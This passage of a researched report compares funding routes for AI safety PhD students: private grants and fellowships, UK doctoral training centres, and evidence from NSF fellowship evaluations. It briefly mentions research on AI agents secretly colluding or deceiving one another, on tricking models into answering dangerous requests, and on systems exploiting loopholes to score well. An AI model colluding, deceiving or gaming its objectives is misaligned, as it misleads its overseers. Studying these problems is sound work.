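Coefficient Giving's predecessor, Open Philanthropy, paid for individual degrees from the start of its AI fellowship. In 2018, in addition to funding seven fellows, it gave two AI researchers scholarships totaling about $159,000 over two years. The money covered tuition, fees, living expenses and travel, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*, which reproduces the funder's description. Each student received about $40,000 per year on average, less than the $50,000 the fellowship provided for stipend and research, not counting tuition.

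The scholarships also had a narrower purpose, which Open Philanthropy described as part of an effort to expand technical AI safety by supporting early-career researchers who shared its values. That same year, it chose its first class of fellows, none of whom worked mainly on alignment.

Grants of this kind later became a regular programme. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $4.8 million over two years for early-career people to work and study in areas related to the long-term future, according to Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. The current programme, described in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, covers master's degrees, PhDs, law and public policy degrees, internships and independent study. Applicants can live in any country and apply at any time.

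Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV, transcripts and answers to a few other questions. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks and may hold a brief interview. Students can apply before they know which universities will admit them, and can use a single application for several similar programmes. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began reviewing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and grants for people moving into AI safety. Coefficient Giving said the arrangement would last several weeks and that it would still make the final decisions itself.

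Applicants must show how the degree would lead to a career that could reduce a global catastrophic risk. They don't need a detailed thesis plan that fits a definition of safety research. Coefficient Giving looks for people who have thought critically about their plans, even if those plans are unlikely to work out.

The programme considers applicants' other funding more directly than Open Philanthropy's fellowship did. Coefficient Giving may reject a promising applicant who already has equivalent support, but it also considers whether that support restricts what the student can study or requires teaching. A student with a full research assistantship can therefore argue that they need a grant because the professor's project leaves no room for safety work. Supporters of full fellowships similarly argue that these let students choose their topics.

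Recipients have to report other income and changes in enrolment, and Coefficient Giving may reduce or shorten the grant as a result. This keeps Coefficient Giving from paying for what another funder would cover, but it makes the grant less predictable for a student whose university might offer support later.

Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients, two of whom used grants for degrees. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft to take a master's in machine learning at University College London. She later co-authored StrongREJECT, a test of whether users can trick language models into answering dangerous requests, and has spent the past two years at the British government's AI Security Institute. Cecil Abungu used a grant in late 2021 for a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge. He said that without it he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree. These are examples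 of what a grant can do, but a funder naturally features its successes, so they aren't evidence of how often grants turn out this well.

### The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship

The Cooperative AI Foundation gives every fellow a small package of support and pays living costs for a few. The package includes yearly budgets for research costs and wellbeing, invitations and travel money for the foundation's events, contact with its researchers, and help publicising the fellow's work.

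In the 2026 round, the foundation also chose a smaller number of Scholars, who receive up to $40,000 a year for living expenses for as long as three years. It fills the gap between the student's existing stipend and that limit. If S is the existing stipend, the yearly top-up is:

top-up = $40,000 − S, or nothing if S is above $40,000

A Scholar with a $25,000 stipend would therefore get $15,000, while one on MIT's standard stipend of $52,764 would get nothing for living costs. The foundation checks each stipend with the university. It says the formula is fairer and does more good than giving everyone the same amount.

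Under this formula, if a university raises a Scholar's stipend from $25,000 to $28,000, the student gains nothing because the foundation's payment falls from $15,000 to $12,000. A department that knows the rule therefore has less reason to give the student a raise. A fixed top-up would avoid this, but it would also give money to students who already have generous stipends.

The Cooperative AI Foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications (5.8%) for 2026. Applications rose 35% from its first round in 2025, which implies about 178 that year. The Scholars ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which suggests there are two or three of them. For most fellows, therefore, the award covers research costs and provides contacts.

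Nine of the 14 described themselves as current PhD students, and the rest included two researchers at MATS and a Harvard undergraduate. Annie Ulichney, a statistics student at Berkeley, already had an NSF graduate fellowship. At NSF's $37,000 rate, she could receive a top-up of at most $3,000 even as a Scholar, so the research budget and community would be worth more to her. Aashiq Muhamed, at Carnegie Mellon, is building tests that examine models' internal workings as well as their behaviour to detect secret collusion between AI agents.

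The foundation selects strictly and defines eligible research differently from the Future of Life Institute. The research must deal with problems involving several agents, at least one of them artificial. The foundation thinks the most important failures of cooperation happen between agents with different goals, so it gives lower priority to research on agents that share a goal. It generally excludes work on aligning one AI system with one person. It would probably reject the previous section's invented proposal for a deception detector unless the student studied how models deceive or collude with one another.

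The Cooperative AI Foundation renews fellows' awards each year as long as their research stays within cooperative AI, even if it no longer matches the original proposal. But a student who became more interested in how a single model reasons could lose the award, even if the new topic were valuable for safety.

### OpenAI's one-year fellowship

OpenAI briefly offered a much larger award to graduate students. In December 2023 it announced $10 million in grants for "superalignment", its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. The $75,000 stipend was 42% higher than MIT's current one, and the research money was seven and a half times what the Future of Life Institute gives its fellows for research each year.

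OpenAI's student fellowship fell between full and partial funding. It could pay for all of a student's living costs and for experiments that a university might not be able to afford, but it lasted only one year. It also made the student's funding depend on one company's strategy. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned, and does not appear to have offered the fellowship again.

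### Partial or full funding?

The most obvious advantage of partial funding is that it costs less. The cost of a five-year MIT doctorate would pay for 63 PhD grants of the Long-Term Future Fund's median size. This ratio doesn't measure their relative value, because many of the small grants supplemented funding from elsewhere. A fair comparison requires estimating how much each type of award made possible that wouldn't have happened without it.

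| Award | What the funder pays | Time to a decision | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute PhD fellowship (paused) | Tuition, up to $40,000 stipend and $10,000 research costs a year | About four months after the deadline | Five years |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2026 round | Research budgets, plus up to $40,000 a year for a few | About 11 weeks after the deadline | Up to three years |
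| Coefficient Giving career grants | Depends on the request | Six weeks is the aim | Depends on the request |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Median of about $10,700 for PhD students | Median of 29 days | Up to 25 months for PhD grants in 2022–24 |

Small grants also cost more to administer per dollar awarded. In the eleven months to March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund handled 825 applications and recommended $6.3 million in grants, or about $7,600 per application. A funder can justify interviews, references and a review of the thesis plan for a full fellowship, but the same effort would make little sense for a $2,500 computer, so small-grant funders have to accept more mistakes.

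A small grant's speed matters most when a student's funding or plans change during the degree. A professor's grant may end early, or a researcher at another university may offer to host a visit in two months. A small grant that is decided quickly can help in both cases, unlike a fellowship with one deadline a year, but slow payment removes some of that advantage.

Full fellowships are much more secure than small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's changing funding bar would have been hard on a student who needed a new grant every year. Even a student with an 80% chance of winning each renewal would have only a 41% chance of winning four in a row. Short grants can also conflict with the academic calendar. A commenter on *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* (2024) quoted a notice on the application page that the fund could not make grants ending after 31 August 2025. A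 student could not have used that round to pay for the academic year starting that autumn.

How much freedom a student gains depends on what the money replaces. Herrmann's grant gave him time he would otherwise have spent teaching. A $15,000 top-up makes a research assistant's life easier, but the student still has to work on the project funded by the professor's grant. A full fellowship removes that obligation for its whole term, though the funder may impose its own definition of eligible research. Partial funding therefore works best for students who already have a sympathetic advisor and a suitable topic. Students who lack either one usually need enough money to give up the assistantship.

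## What do government-funded doctoral training centres offer?

In a doctoral training centre, a public funder pays a university to set up a programme on a theme, and the university recruits students to it. Winners of a private fellowship, by contrast, usually have to find a supervisor who will take on their safety project. Two British centres have AI safety as their theme. King's College London runs Safe and Trusted AI with Imperial College London, and the University of York runs SAINTS (Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems). SAINTS plans to train 60 people, more than the 53 whom Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute have supported through their technical PhD fellowships. Neither centre concentrates on the risks from advanced general AI that led those two funders to pay for doctorates.

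### From research council to student

UKRI invites universities to propose centres and chooses which to fund. Each grant lets a university admit a new group of students each year for several years. The students in each group take courses together, and then each writes a thesis under a supervisor. UKRI sets rules on stipends, fees and nationality but leaves the choice of students to the university. Open Philanthropy selected individual fellows itself but had no say in who supervised them.

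In March 2024 the UK government announced 65 doctoral training centres across engineering and the physical sciences, which would train more than 4,000 students with over £1 billion from government, business, charities and universities. That is about £250,000 per student, although partners' contributions often include staff time and equipment.

The two safety centres received AI funding in separate rounds. Safe and Trusted AI was part of a £100 million UKRI investment, according to King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019). SAINTS was one of 12 centres that shared £117 million, according to the University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023). An equal share would be £9.75 million, or £162,500 for each of the 60 planned students, though SAINTS's actual share may be higher or lower. Four years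 of the minimum studentship cost about £108,000 at current rates, so an equal share would leave roughly £54,000 per student for teaching, travel and running the centre.

### Safe and Trusted AI

The London centre (STAI CDT) specialises in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules. A hospital robot's planning program might contain the rule "never enter a lift with a patient's bed in it", and a second program could check every plan against that rule before the robot moved. Most modern AI systems instead store what they have learned in millions or billions of numbers, which people can't read in this way. According to the STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts*, the centre calls a system safe when there is some assurance that it behaves correctly, whether it is a spam filter or a future system more capable than people.

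Students spend four years at the STAI CDT and register at King's or Imperial, depending on where their main supervisor works. They take technical courses and classes in ethics and responsible research, do a group project with companies and go on a yearly retreat, according to the centre's *PhD programme*. Companies also set problems for students, sponsor some projects and offer placements. Industry has committed more than £1 million to the centre.

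Meroño Peñuela (2022) advertised 12 funded places for October 2023, when the centre welcomed its fifth yearly group. For the smaller 2024 round, the STAI CDT's *Apply Now* listed at least four "aligned" studentships, whose holders would join the centre's training but be funded from elsewhere. The centre's own funding for new students had probably run out by then.

Applicants in that round ranked up to three projects from a list or proposed their own, and wrote a three- or four-page research proposal for their first choice. Current PhD students could apply, but they would have had to withdraw and start again. Private fellowships are much easier to use partway through a degree.

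Three of the 2024 studentships came with an expected stipend of £21,237 and at least £2,500 a year for research costs. The fourth, which the telecoms company BT helped to fund, paid £2,000 more and was open only to home students, broadly those who are British or have settled status. The research allowance was about a third of the $10,000 that the Future of Life Institute gives its fellows.

The application page still describes the 2024 round. King's College London says it now has its own doctoral programme in safe, trusted and responsible AI, which builds on the centre. A new applicant interested in the same subjects would probably start with that programme.

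### SAINTS at York

SAINTS trains people to show that AI-enabled autonomous systems are safe and stay safe as the systems and their surroundings change. The systems include vehicles, robots and software that acts with little human supervision, such as a program that recommends treatment in a hospital. The centre recruits from law, philosophy, sociology and health sciences as well as computing. Students who can't program attend a short course before they start.

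The University of York's *SAINTS CDT* plans to admit about 12 students a year for five years. The first group of 11 started in September 2024 (SAINTS CDT, 2025). Taught courses and teamwork take up much of the first six months of the four-year programme. After that, students spend more time on their own projects and can go on "research exchanges" with companies, regulators or other public bodies.

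York asks applicants to explain how their interests fit one of the centre's two research themes, but not to submit a research proposal or name a preferred supervisor. The academics who read these statements don't see the applicants' names. Shortlisted applicants attend an interview and a day of group discussions, where assessors look at how well they work with others. In 2025, applications closed on 19 May and York planned to send offers in the week of 16 June. This process gives someone without contacts in AI safety a better chance than one that requires applicants to find a willing professor first.

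Students and supervisors agree on a project only after the centre has made its offer. The choice also depends on the supervisor's team and the available data and case studies. SAINTS has more than 30 partners, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*, and they supply some of this material. One partner, NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control, told the University of York that it valued the centre's emphasis on safety assurance because regulators must approve NATS's systems and keep assessing them.

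Home students at SAINTS can now receive up to £10,000 a year on top of their stipends through the UK government's TechExpert scheme, which supports 500 domestic doctoral students in technologies the government considers a priority. In return, they must spend up to 10 days a year on extra activities, such as encouraging people to take up careers in technology, according to the University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025). The list of participating centres includes SAINTS but not Safe and Trusted AI.

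| | Safe and Trusted AI | SAINTS |
|---|---|---|
| First students | 2019 | 2024 |
| Places | 12 advertised for 2023, at least 4 aligned places for 2024 | About 12 a year, 60 in total |
| Length | Four years | Four years |
| UKRI programme | £100 million across several centres | £117 million across 12 centres |
| Yearly stipend | £21,237 expected for 2024–25 | £31,000 for home students and £21,000 for international students, as advertised for 2026 |
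| Admissions in late 2026 | No new round announced on its application page | Competition for 2027 entry due in November or December |

### What the students work on

The table below sorts 54 students at Safe and Trusted AI by the main aim of their short project summaries in the centre's online listings, counting each student once. The sample isn't random. It includes students from the first group, the 2021 group, the 2024 group and the years between, some of them aligned students. The row for advanced general AI is deliberately generous and includes anyone who wrote about aligning AI agents with human values or preventing them from exploiting loopholes in their goals, even if they didn't mention highly capable systems.

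SAINTS sets projects after admission, so its column shows the nine topics York listed for applicants in 2025. Some of these topics may attract many more students than others.

| Main aim | Safe and Trusted AI students | SAINTS topics |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, testing and monitoring | 7 (13%) | 1 |
| Assurance of physical and other autonomous systems | 2 (4%) | 5 |
| Explanation | 12 (22%) | 1 |
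| Social effects, including bias | 9 (17%) | 2 |
| Risks from advanced general AI | 4 (7%) | 0 |
| Other AI, or no clear topic | 20 (37%) | 0 |
| **Total** | **54** | **9** |

Two of the four students in the advanced AI row, Jazon Szabo and Alex Jackson, joined the first group at the STAI CDT to work on value alignment. Matt MacDermott, in the 2021 group, was studying safe reinforcement learning and had a wider interest in alignment. Basak Kocaoglu, whom the STAI CDT lists for 2024, looks for loopholes that let a system score well without doing what its designers wanted.

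Five others could arguably be counted with them, including Richard Willis, who studied how incentives lead AI agents to cooperate, and Nathalie Kirch, who works on the internal workings and robustness of language models. Counting all five would raise the share to 17%. Of Open Philanthropy's fellows, 27% worked mainly on alignment when the funder chose them.

Verification is the closest match to the London centre's original purpose. Patrick Henriksen and Benedikt Brückner both worked on verifying neural networks. The robust image classifier proposed earlier would train on damaging small changes to a picture, while verification tries to prove that no such change exists. For an image x with the correct label c, it tries to show that

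score of c on x′ > score of every other label on x′, for all x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ 8

There are far too many possible images to test one by one, so a simple verifier works with ranges. Suppose one unit in the network computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and continues until it has a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the proof is complete.

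These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so a simple verifier may fail to prove that a safe network is safe. More exact methods take much longer on large networks. Verification also needs a precise statement of what the system must do. "Don't deceive the user" is much harder to write as an inequality than "don't change the label", so it is unclear how much of this work will carry over to the most capable language models.

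Other students test systems without trying to prove how they behave on every possible input. The STAI CDT reported that Shahin Honarvar presented Turbulence, a method for testing language models that write code. Turbulence tests a model on many versions of the same small programming problem, with details such as the numbers changed. A model that solves some versions and fails others probably hasn't learned a reliable general method, even if it scores well on a test with one version of each problem.

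SAINTS's topics are closer to the methods engineers use to approve aircraft and medical devices. One topic is the dynamic safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case for software that recommends sepsis treatments might depend on claims that the patients in the training data resemble the hospital's patients and that doctors can overrule the software. If the hospital starts treating a different group of patients, the first claim may no longer be true. A dynamic safety case includes a plan for noticing such changes and updating the argument while the system is in use.

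The Future of Life Institute would probably reject many of these projects because they deal with smaller disasters. Mackenzie Jorgensen's thesis at the London centre was about the harm that automated classification can do in high-stakes decisions (STAI CDT, 2025). Her papers on fairness, listed by Northumbria University, resemble the invented lending project that did not meet the institute's definition. The public centres define safety more broadly, and their industrial partners tend to bring problems they already face.

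York's reading list for applicants includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, two well-known papers by researchers concerned about advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, one of Open Philanthropy's fellows, is the first author of the second. A SAINTS student could probably study how people can oversee more capable systems if a supervisor and suitable data were available.

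### Where graduates go

Safe and Trusted AI has described what some of its graduates do but doesn't appear to have published figures for all of them. Six graduates spoke at its 2026 retreat, according to the STAI CDT (2026). Benedikt Brückner had worked at a start-up, and Alex Jackson had led a project funded by ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. The other four talked about postdoctoral research, one of them abroad. Richard Willis, one of the four, worked on a project funded by the British government's AI Security Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

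The centre invited these speakers to show current students a range of careers, so their jobs are weak evidence of how common each path is. The examples of Brückner and Jackson also show that it would be hard to judge the centre from job titles, since a start-up might sell verification tools or have nothing to do with safety.

A centre can publish figures on what its graduates go on to do. The University of Edinburgh's *Alumni Destinations* shows where graduates of a biomedical AI centre that recruited from 2019 to 2023 were working in autumn 2025. Industry and academia each employed 42%, research organisations 11% and healthcare 5%. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 19 graduates, but an applicant can still learn more from them than from a few success stories.

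SAINTS has no PhD graduates yet, since its first full-time students are due to finish in 2028. York says many partners expect to offer jobs to SAINTS students.

### Centres and grants outside Britain

Germany has a similar programme in Munich, the relAI school (short for "reliable AI"). It belongs to the Technical University and Ludwig Maximilian University, and the federal government helps to fund it. It trains master's and doctoral students together in safety, security, privacy and responsibility, with applications such as medicine and robotics. German doctoral candidates usually hold paid posts, and the school adds courses and a community. British centres normally provide the stipend as well.

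Amazon's cloud-computing business pays for part of a similar arrangement at the University of Pennsylvania. With its support, the university's ASSET Center, which works on trustworthy AI, named 12 doctoral scholars in 2025. One of them, Alex Shypula, who works on making AI-written programs more trustworthy, was already in his third year and had an advisor. This kind of award can help current students quickly, but it depends on a company's continued interest.

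In the United States, NSF instead funded professors' research projects on making AI systems safe through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which invited proposals in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures contributed to its planned budget of $20 million. Professors could use the money to hire PhD students as research assistants. Students applied to a university and a professor in the usual way, and might never have dealt with the programme themselves.

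Safety grants to professors directly address the shortage of such funding, because a professor who wins one can offer assistantships on safety. The grant also pays for equipment and the professor's own time, which a fellowship seldom does. But the professor has already chosen the project, and a grant of three years or so is shorter than the typical American doctorate. If it isn't renewed, the student may have to change topics to stay funded.

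NSF announced its first awards, worth $10.9 million, in October 2023. At MIT's current rates, a research assistant costs a grant about $119,000 a year, including stipend, reduced tuition, insurance and overhead. The first awards would therefore cover at most about 92 years of student support, or 18 five-year degrees, and the real number must be lower because professors also spend grants on other things. For Open Philanthropy, contributing still had an advantage over its fellowship, because NSF added public money and used its own reviewers to choose the projects.

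### Good supervision, little flexibility

The main advantage of a training centre for students is that it already has supervisors. SAINTS students don't have to persuade a professor that safety is a respectable topic, and about ten classmates can comment on their work. Some of the community also extends beyond the centre. In 2022, PhD students at London universities organised a workshop with support from Safe and Trusted AI, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the prizes, according to Imperial College London's *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022*. Hana Kopecka, a student from Safe and Trusted AI's first group, was one of the first-prize winners.

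Publicly funded centres also have a clearer public record. UKRI (2023) published a summary of York's proposal before any students arrived. York's promises included research that would "promote transparency" and help to hold people to account when they blame a failure on a system's complexity. Outsiders can compare these promises with what the students produce, but they can't do the same for the Future of Life Institute, whose plans are unpublished. The record is still incomplete for both centres because their results are harder to find than their promises.

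The same proposal makes it harder to change direction. York described its themes in 2023, about five months after ChatGPT made language models famous, and its last students should start in 2028 and finish in 2032. The London centre faced a similar problem because it chose symbolic AI in 2019, before the rapid progress of large neural networks. Its students adapted. None of the 11 in the first group mentioned large language models in their summaries, but at least three of the 12 listed for 2024 did. Katharine Sparks, for example, wants to combine language models with structured stores of facts, because the models alone can't guarantee consistent answers. Supervisors can interpret a theme broadly, but a centre can't easily replace them if the field moves away from what they know.

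Students are also tied to a few places. A SAINTS student who found an ideal supervisor in Toronto could not take the stipend there, as they could with portable funding. York's projects are flexible, but only within the range of its own staff and partners.

Nationality makes a large difference to who benefits. Safe and Trusted AI limited international students to 30% of each group, which would be three people in a group of 12. York doesn't give a percentage but says international places are limited, and in 2025 it advertised its law places only to applicants who qualified for home fees, according to the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Because of the government's top-up, home students now also get £10,000 a year more than international students in the same York programme, or £40,000 over four years, according to the university's advertisement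 for 2026, *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*.

British taxpayers may reasonably want their money to train people who are likely to stay in Britain. A private funder trying to reduce a global risk has less reason to consider nationality and can accept the strongest applicants from anywhere. Private funders can therefore add most where the centres can't help: with international applicants, students who have already started a PhD elsewhere, and research on advanced AI that no centre has staff to supervise.

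## Does a student's own funding change the advisor, university or topic?

A student with their own funding should be able to choose an advisor and a topic more freely than one who depends on a professor's grant. The best evidence comes from NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, whose winners report slightly more freedom to choose research projects than similar students who narrowly missed the award, but show no clear advantage in changing advisors. Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of AI safety fellows.

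### How a fellowship could create a place

At the MIT rates given earlier, a research assistant costs a professor about $119,000 a year in grant money. A Future of Life Institute fellow would cost the professor about $25,000, mainly to raise the institute's $40,000 stipend to MIT's standard level. A professor with time for five students but grants for only four could therefore take a fellow as the fifth, even if the fellow's topic was unrelated to the grants.

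The money should also help after the student arrives. A fellow can decline work on the professor's grants without losing their income. If the professor objects, the fellow can look for another advisor and keep the funding, which makes the professor more likely to compromise.

Supporters also hope that fellowships will ease the shortage of professors who can supervise safety research. A professor who has never worked on safety can try it through one student at little cost, and may later apply for safety grants. Some fellows become professors, as Andrew Ilyas and Zhijing Jin have. A new professor who takes one safety student a year, each staying for the median 5.7 years, would supervise about six at a time. One such appointment could add more supervision than persuading several busy professors to take an extra student each.

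### Admissions, time and withdrawn money

Universities choose their PhD students before most outside funders choose their fellows. Admissions committees in the United States usually decide between January and March, while the Future of Life Institute promised to make its latest round of offers by the end of March. Applicants could tell a professor that they had applied for the fellowship, but they couldn't promise to bring the funding. An outside award is therefore more useful for choosing between offers than for getting one.

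Whether a fellowship can affect a student's choice of university depends on when it is awarded. NSF announced 1,000 fellowships on 8 April 2025 and another 500 in June (UW–Madison, 2025). A winner in April who was still choosing a university had a week before the usual deadline of 15 April. By June, new students had normally made their choice. Open Philanthropy's fellowship was even less likely to influence where its fellows studied, because 35 of the 41 had already started their PhDs.

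A professor's time can limit the number of students more than money does. If the professor in the earlier example had time for only four students, the fellow would take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone else. The group might do more safety research, but it would not train more people. This is probably most likely with well-known safety advisors, because students interested in safety tend to apply to the same few professors.

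More than half of the 53 fellows supported by Open Philanthropy or the Future of Life Institute's technical PhD programme were at Berkeley or Stanford. Students this strong would probably have gone to leading departments anyway, though portable funding could have spread them more widely. The anthropologist John Hawks described a similar pattern in *How the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship is slowly turning into a dissertation grant*. Harvard had as many NSF fellows as the California State University system, and more than half of Harvard's were already graduate students, many of them working closely with an advisor on research that would become their thesis.

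Universities also often reduce their own support when a student wins an outside award. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship pays the normal stipend of the student's PhD programme, up to $40,000, according to Oregon State University. If that is right, a student whose department pays $34,000 would receive $34,000 from the institute instead. The department would save that money, and the student would gain independence but no extra income. Some departments add a bonus or let the student use the university's support in a later year.

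NSF fellows have another reason to stay on good terms with a professor who has grants. Their fellowship pays for three years, so they need other funding for nearly half of a typical degree. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship pays for five years, which leaves a much smaller gap. In this respect, its fellows should be freer than NSF fellows to choose an advisor without grants.

### The advisor's signature

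The Future of Life Institute requires advisors to confirm their support for a fellow's safety research, which gives professors back some control over what their students research. The rule can also protect students, because a professor who has promised the funder to support a project will find it awkward to push the student towards another one.

However, a confirmation only shows that the professor allows the research, and a professor who knows nothing about AI safety can give one. Supervisors of the institute's postdoctoral fellows must promise mentoring as well as support, according to Harvard University's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, although PhD students usually need more mentoring than postdocs.

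Critics in online discussions have argued that the rule shuts out research that no professor yet recognises as worthwhile. One accepted that the requirement was reasonable, even necessary, but still considered it a major problem. This critic wanted students to look for new approaches to aligning AI systems at least as capable as people, and argued that journals, conferences and professors can't judge such work because no academic field has formed around the central problems. A student would have to find one of the few sympathetic professors, and the institute's list of professors doesn't show which ones are sympathetic.

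The critics suggested that funders tell students that the purpose of the money is not to win academic approval. Funders could also promise at least two years of support, require few results in that time, and let experienced alignment researchers judge how a student's thinking develops over a year or more of occasional mentoring. This would move the decision from professors to a small group of alignment researchers, who have their own views about which ideas are promising.

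Others replied that students need supervision as well as money. One grantmaker doubted that unconditional stipends of one to three years would be the best use of even a much larger budget, because young researchers might lack mentors, useful feedback or access to the most advanced models. Another participant said that funders had already given many grants to people new to the field, and that the grants for independent research after a MATS project seemed to have produced relatively little. A critic answered that those grants were far from a real test of the idea.

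A defender of the PhD pointed out that professors are judged partly by their students' success, so they want students to publish well-regarded papers and find good jobs. Critics see this incentive as a problem, because an advisor who wants papers to be well received has a reason to steer a student towards questions that reviewers already understand.

The critics are probably right that the system discourages very unusual research, but removing the confirmation rule would not change much. A PhD student needs an advisor to graduate, whoever pays the stipend. Without the rule, the institute could fund a few more students whose advisors would tolerate safety research but not vouch for it. Research that no professor will supervise needs a grant outside a PhD. For students whose advisors are willing but inexperienced, a funder could pay for a second mentor elsewhere, much as the Long-Term Future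 Fund paid for Alan Chan to visit David Krueger.

### Only anecdotes about safety fellows

Safety fellows have published very little about how their awards affected their choice of advisor. Neither Open Philanthropy nor the Future of Life Institute appears to have released a survey on the question. Existing PhD students must have given some relevant answers to the institute's application questions, but the institute hasn't published them.

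A few careers are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. Collin Burns won his Open Philanthropy fellowship when he could still choose an advisor, but he already had a place at Berkeley and a former collaborator there. Yawen Duan moved from Cambridge to Oxford and may have taken the funding along, if both listings refer to the same award.

The institute could learn more by comparing its fellows with the applicants it interviewed but turned down. It could ask both groups who advised them, whether they had changed advisors and what they worked on. But even if the two funders compared all 53 fellows with 53 runners-up, a gap of less than about 19 percentage points could easily be due to chance. NSF has far larger groups to compare, since it reports naming 1,470 honorable mentions in 2026 alone.

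### What happened to NSF fellows

The most thorough study of portable doctoral funding is *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation’s Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues, 2014), which NSF commissioned from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In 2012 the researchers surveyed people who had won the fellowship or received an honorable mention between 1994 and 2011. In total, 7,014 fellows and 3,199 people with honorable mentions replied, 78% of those contacted.

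NSF gives fellowships to the applicants it thinks are strongest, so a simple comparison of fellows with honorable mentions would be misleading. NSF's expert panels had sorted applicants into quality groups. Everyone in the top group was highly recommended for a fellowship, while the second group included both fellows and honorable mentions. The researchers compared only people in the second group, whose applications the panels had rated similarly.

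They then used what they knew about each person's background to estimate that person's probability of winning, e. They weighted each fellow by 1/e and each person with an honorable mention by 1/(1 − e). For people with an 80% chance of winning, this gave a fellow a weight of 1.25 and someone with an honorable mention a weight of 5. The weighting made the two groups' recorded backgrounds similar, but it could not correct for differences missing from the data, such as how strongly NSF's staff preferred one application to another.

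The table shows some of the results for graduate school. The researchers measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much students' answers varied.

| Outcome | Effect of the fellowship | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose research projects | +0.10 | Yes |
| Ease of changing advisors | +0.02 | No |
| Ease of changing departments | −0.05 | No |
| Changed field of study | −0.06 | No |
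| Chances to do research through training | −0.10 | Yes |
| Papers presented at international meetings | +0.13 | Yes |
| Journal articles during the degree | +0.06 | No |
| Applied for a grant as a lead researcher | −0.34 | Yes |
| Completed a PhD within ten years | +0.44 | Yes |

The fellowship had a small effect on project choice. The average fellow reported more freedom than about 54% of the students with honorable mentions, when 50% would mean no difference. The fellowship had no significant effect on how easily students thought they could change advisors, although one alternative analysis that accounted for students' universities and demographics found a small positive effect (0.13). These answers describe how easy a change seemed, so they don't show whether the fellowship affected which laboratory students first joined.

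The comparison group may explain part of the weak result. An honorable mention can help a student win other funding or a place at a leading university, so many of the students without the fellowship probably had good support. The study therefore measures the benefit of an NSF fellowship over the next best option. This is more useful for estimating additionality than a comparison with unfunded students, because strong applicants seldom lack other funding.

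The extra independence had drawbacks. Bartolone and colleagues found that fellows were less likely to have held research assistantships, and professors said fellows missed out on larger and more complex projects. This was less of a problem in departments where every student joined a laboratory. A safety fellow who avoids a professor's grants may also lose access to the computing and colleagues those grants pay for. Fellows may not see these drawbacks as serious, however. In an earlier evaluation by Goldsmith, Presley and Cooley, published in 2002, only 5% complained of having less opportunity to work with professors on research, and 6% mentioned isolation.

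The largest benefit in the table is a higher chance of completing a PhD within ten years, although fellows who finished didn't do so any faster. Earlier studies also found higher completion rates. In the 2002 evaluation, 65–69% of fellows in the second quality group finished within 11 years, compared with 63–65% of those with honorable mentions. If the fellowship caused that gap of roughly two to four points, it led to one extra PhD for every 25 to 50 fellows. The 2014 study is better evidence of cause and effect because of its careful weighting.

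After their degrees, fellows also published more papers, gave more presentations, won more grants and were more likely to work in higher education than people with honorable mentions, according to NORC's *Employment and Professional Productivity of Graduate Research Fellowship Program Fellows (1994–2011)* (2015). Some of this may be due to prestige, since a well-known award on a CV can help someone win another. None of these outcomes shows whether a fellow stayed with a particular topic.

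The evidence for the professor's side of the theory comes from interviews. University administrators told the evaluators that NSF's money freed other funds for students without fellowships. The evaluators interviewed more than 150 people at 24 universities, but each university's own NSF coordinator helped choose the interviewees, and people who manage a programme may see it favourably. Interviews also can't show how often a department admitted an extra student because of the savings.

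These findings apply only partly to AI safety. NSF supports US citizens, nationals and permanent residents across the sciences, while the safety fellowships accept students from any country. Many foreign students depend on research assistantships, so a fellowship might change their choices more. A five-year award should also give students more independence than NSF's three-year one. On the other hand, NSF doesn't require fellows to find an advisor who supports a particular kind of research. About half of the computing fellows from 2009–2011 also said that other fellowships in their field were more desirable than NSF's, which suggests that strong computing students already had attractive options.

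### NSF's changing numbers and rules

An AI safety student can hold an NSF fellowship and study any eligible topic, so cuts to the programme affect how much private money is needed. NSF usually gave about 2,000 awards a year. In April 2025 it halved that number, then added 500 awards two months later, mostly in fields the Trump administration considered priorities, including AI, as Scientific American reported. The 2026 total rose to a record of about 2,500.

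*NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NSF expects to make only 1,500 awards for 2027. If NSF again receives nearly 14,000 applications, the success rate would fall from about 18% to 11%. The White House requested deep cuts to the programme for both 2026 and 2027, then in July 2026 proposed expanding it. A student deciding whether to apply for a PhD can't predict how many fellowships there will be a year later.

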